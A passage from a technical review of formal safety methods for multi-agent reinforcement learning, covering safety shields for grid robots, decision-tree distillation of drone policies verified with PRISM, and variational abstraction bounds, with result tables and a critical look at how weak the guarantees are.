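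An engineer writes such a plan as a short "shield process", which can branch or repeat and specifies the states the team may enter next. The program turns this process into a central shield and then into a local shield for each agent. Each local shield tracks the set of situations consistent with its agent's observations so far, similar to a belief state without probabilities. It permits only actions that are safe in all of those situations.

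Yang and Yoshida compared two shield processes. The cautious one has a single rule for all safe states, so an action must be acceptable in all of them, and the robots often have to stay where they are. The permissive one has a separate branch for each combination of observations, which rules out fewer actions. In the tests below, the robots chose at random among their permitted actions. The figures are percentages of runs. A sight radius of 1 means a robot sees only the neighbouring cells, and "No safe action" means a local shield found no action it could guarantee was safe.

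| Robots and grid | Sight radius | Collisions, no shield | All reach targets: no shield | Cautious shield | Permissive shield | No safe action, permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on 4×4 | 2 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 5.1 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 1 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 5.5 | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 0 | 72.7 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| 3 on 3×3 | 1 | 98.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 29.2 | 36.3 |
| 3 on 4×4 | 2 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 53.3 | 2.2 |
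| 3 on 4×4 | 1 | 96.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 25.6 | 41.4 |

Neither shield allowed a collision in any setting. But on the 4-by-4 grids, robots with the cautious shield reached their targets less often than robots that moved at random with no shield. On a 3-by-3 grid with two robots, policies trained or tested with the cautious shield did only slightly better than choosing at random among the actions it permitted.

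The permissive shield was much more useful. In the same 3-by-3 test, a policy trained with it was among the best at reaching targets, and so was a policy trained without a shield and given this one afterwards. The second result is encouraging for distillation because it suggests that an engineer can sometimes add a shield to a finished student with little loss in performance. A policy trained with a collision penalty instead of a shield collided less over time but still had some collisions.

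The collision count does not include runs in which the shield ran out of guaranteed actions, which are reported in the last column of the table. With three robots that could see only neighbouring cells on the larger grid, this happened to the permissive shield in 41.4% of runs. Seeing one cell farther reduced the figure to 2.2%. A real robot would still have to do something at that point, and standing still does not solve the problem if another robot may be about to enter its cell.

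In deployment, the robots don't need to exchange messages or share a view of the state, but they must run matching shields and keep their step counts in sync. The tests were very small, with at most three robots on grids of up to 25 cells. Larger problems may be difficult because a local shield tracks sets of possible situations, and the number of sets can grow exponentially.

All the shields described so far require a discrete model and a safety rule in advance. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn a shield without either in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but only for teams in which every agent observes the full state.

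### Checking a decision tree instead of the policy

Yang and Yoshida also used PRISM, a model checker that computes the probability that a finite-state system ever reaches a particular kind of state. They left the robots' policies unspecified and computed the best and worst cases. For the two blind robots, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was zero even in the worst case.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use PRISM to check trained policies. The policies control five simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets and exchange short coded messages. A neural network is too complex for PRISM, so they distil each drone's network into a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that ends in an action. The student tree is used only for the check. The drones keep their original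 networks, so the check does not reduce their performance and needs no extra information in deployment.

Each tree learned from 100,000 examples and has about 1,800 internal nodes. On new examples, it chose the same action as the network 97.9% of the time. Trees given only the drone's raw observations did so 78.2% of the time. The difference came from 50 features that Farooq and Iqbal designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received. When the networks exchanged continuous signals instead of discrete codes, the trees matched them only about 85% of the time, even after the researchers sorted the signals into 128 groups. Having a team communicate in discrete codes can therefore make it easier to verify.

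As in CESMA, errors add up across the team, so at least one of the five trees can choose a different action from its network on up to 10.5% of steps.

Even with trees, modelling all five drones together would take too long, so PRISM checks each of the ten pairs separately, and Farooq and Iqbal add up the collision probabilities. In each check, the other three drones appear only as random processes with probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The whole process took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

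### What the Monte Carlo comparison supports

In PRISM, 16 of 18 requirements held, including all five safety requirements. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the results apply to the networks themselves. The table shows some of the results.

| Event during an episode | Trees, computed by PRISM | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
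| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All three targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees were slightly less safe and less successful than the networks in every comparison, so here the check gave a conservative estimate of the networks' safety. One reason is that the model makes each tree occasionally act at random, to represent cases that the tree classifies poorly. Without these random actions, the computed collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%. The comparison does not include the other two safety requirements, which concern deadlock and staying in contact.

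Farooq and Iqbal state that their bounds are not provably conservative, because the trees differ from the networks, the random actions only approximate those differences, and the model of the other drones is an estimate. Their worst-case calculation for seven drones allows an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. That error alone exceeds the 1% limit on collision probability, although they write that the probability would remain well below it. For five drones, the same calculation adds 0.8 points to the computed 0.3%, which also exceeds the limit.

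They do prove one formal link between tree and network:

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + T·ε

This is the same kind of bound as the one for behaviour cloning. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound on the collision probability is about 420%, which the paper acknowledges guarantees nothing. The bound would fall below 1% only if the trees and networks disagreed on fewer than one step in 28,000.

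The simulation alone is stronger evidence about the networks than the model check. If the 10,000 episodes were independent, a measured collision rate of 0.2% implies a true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, with no assumptions about trees. Both results apply only to this simulator and its random starting positions.

Farooq and Iqbal suggest that an engineer could reuse the trees to check other starting positions, such as drones that begin close together. This would be useful, but 68% of the disagreements they found between trees and networks occurred in crowded areas. Clustered starts would therefore put the drones where the trees are the least reliable copies of the networks. The engineer would have to measure the agreement again before relying on the new result.

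### A formal guarantee for the copy

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, avoid the gap between tree and network by deploying the simplified policy. Their method uses observations of a trained policy acting in an environment with unknown rules to learn a small finite-state model and a copy of the policy that works in this model. A model checker can analyse the copy in the model, and the same copy then controls the real system.

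The remaining question is how far the model differs from reality. Delgrange and colleagues measure this by the transition loss L, the average total variation distance between the next state that the model predicts and the one that actually follows. They prove that the average error in the computed probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most:

γ·L/(1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives less weight to later events. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts about 13% as much as a crash at the start. The average is over states that the copied policy visits in the real environment, so the bound does not depend on how closely that policy imitates the original. The method also ensures that a safe state and an unsafe one never share a code in the model.

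Running the copy for about 33,400 steps is enough to estimate an upper limit on L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. An engineer can therefore check the guarantee in practice, unlike a bound that depends on the recoverability u.

The measured values were too high for the guarantee to be useful. In five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, the estimated loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 0.99, even a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on the error in a probability. The bound falls below 1 only if γ is below about 0.83, which gives almost no weight to anything more than about two dozen steps ahead. Guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point at γ = 0.99 would require a loss of about 0.0001. The true loss may be lower, because the estimates also count randomness in the model's predictions as error.

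The simplified copies eventually earned about as much reward as the original policies, but the model was too coarse to certify their safety. Delgrange and colleagues tested single agents that observe the full state and left teams to future work. For a local student, the method would also have to represent what the student remembers, since two histories that end in the same observation can call for different actions.
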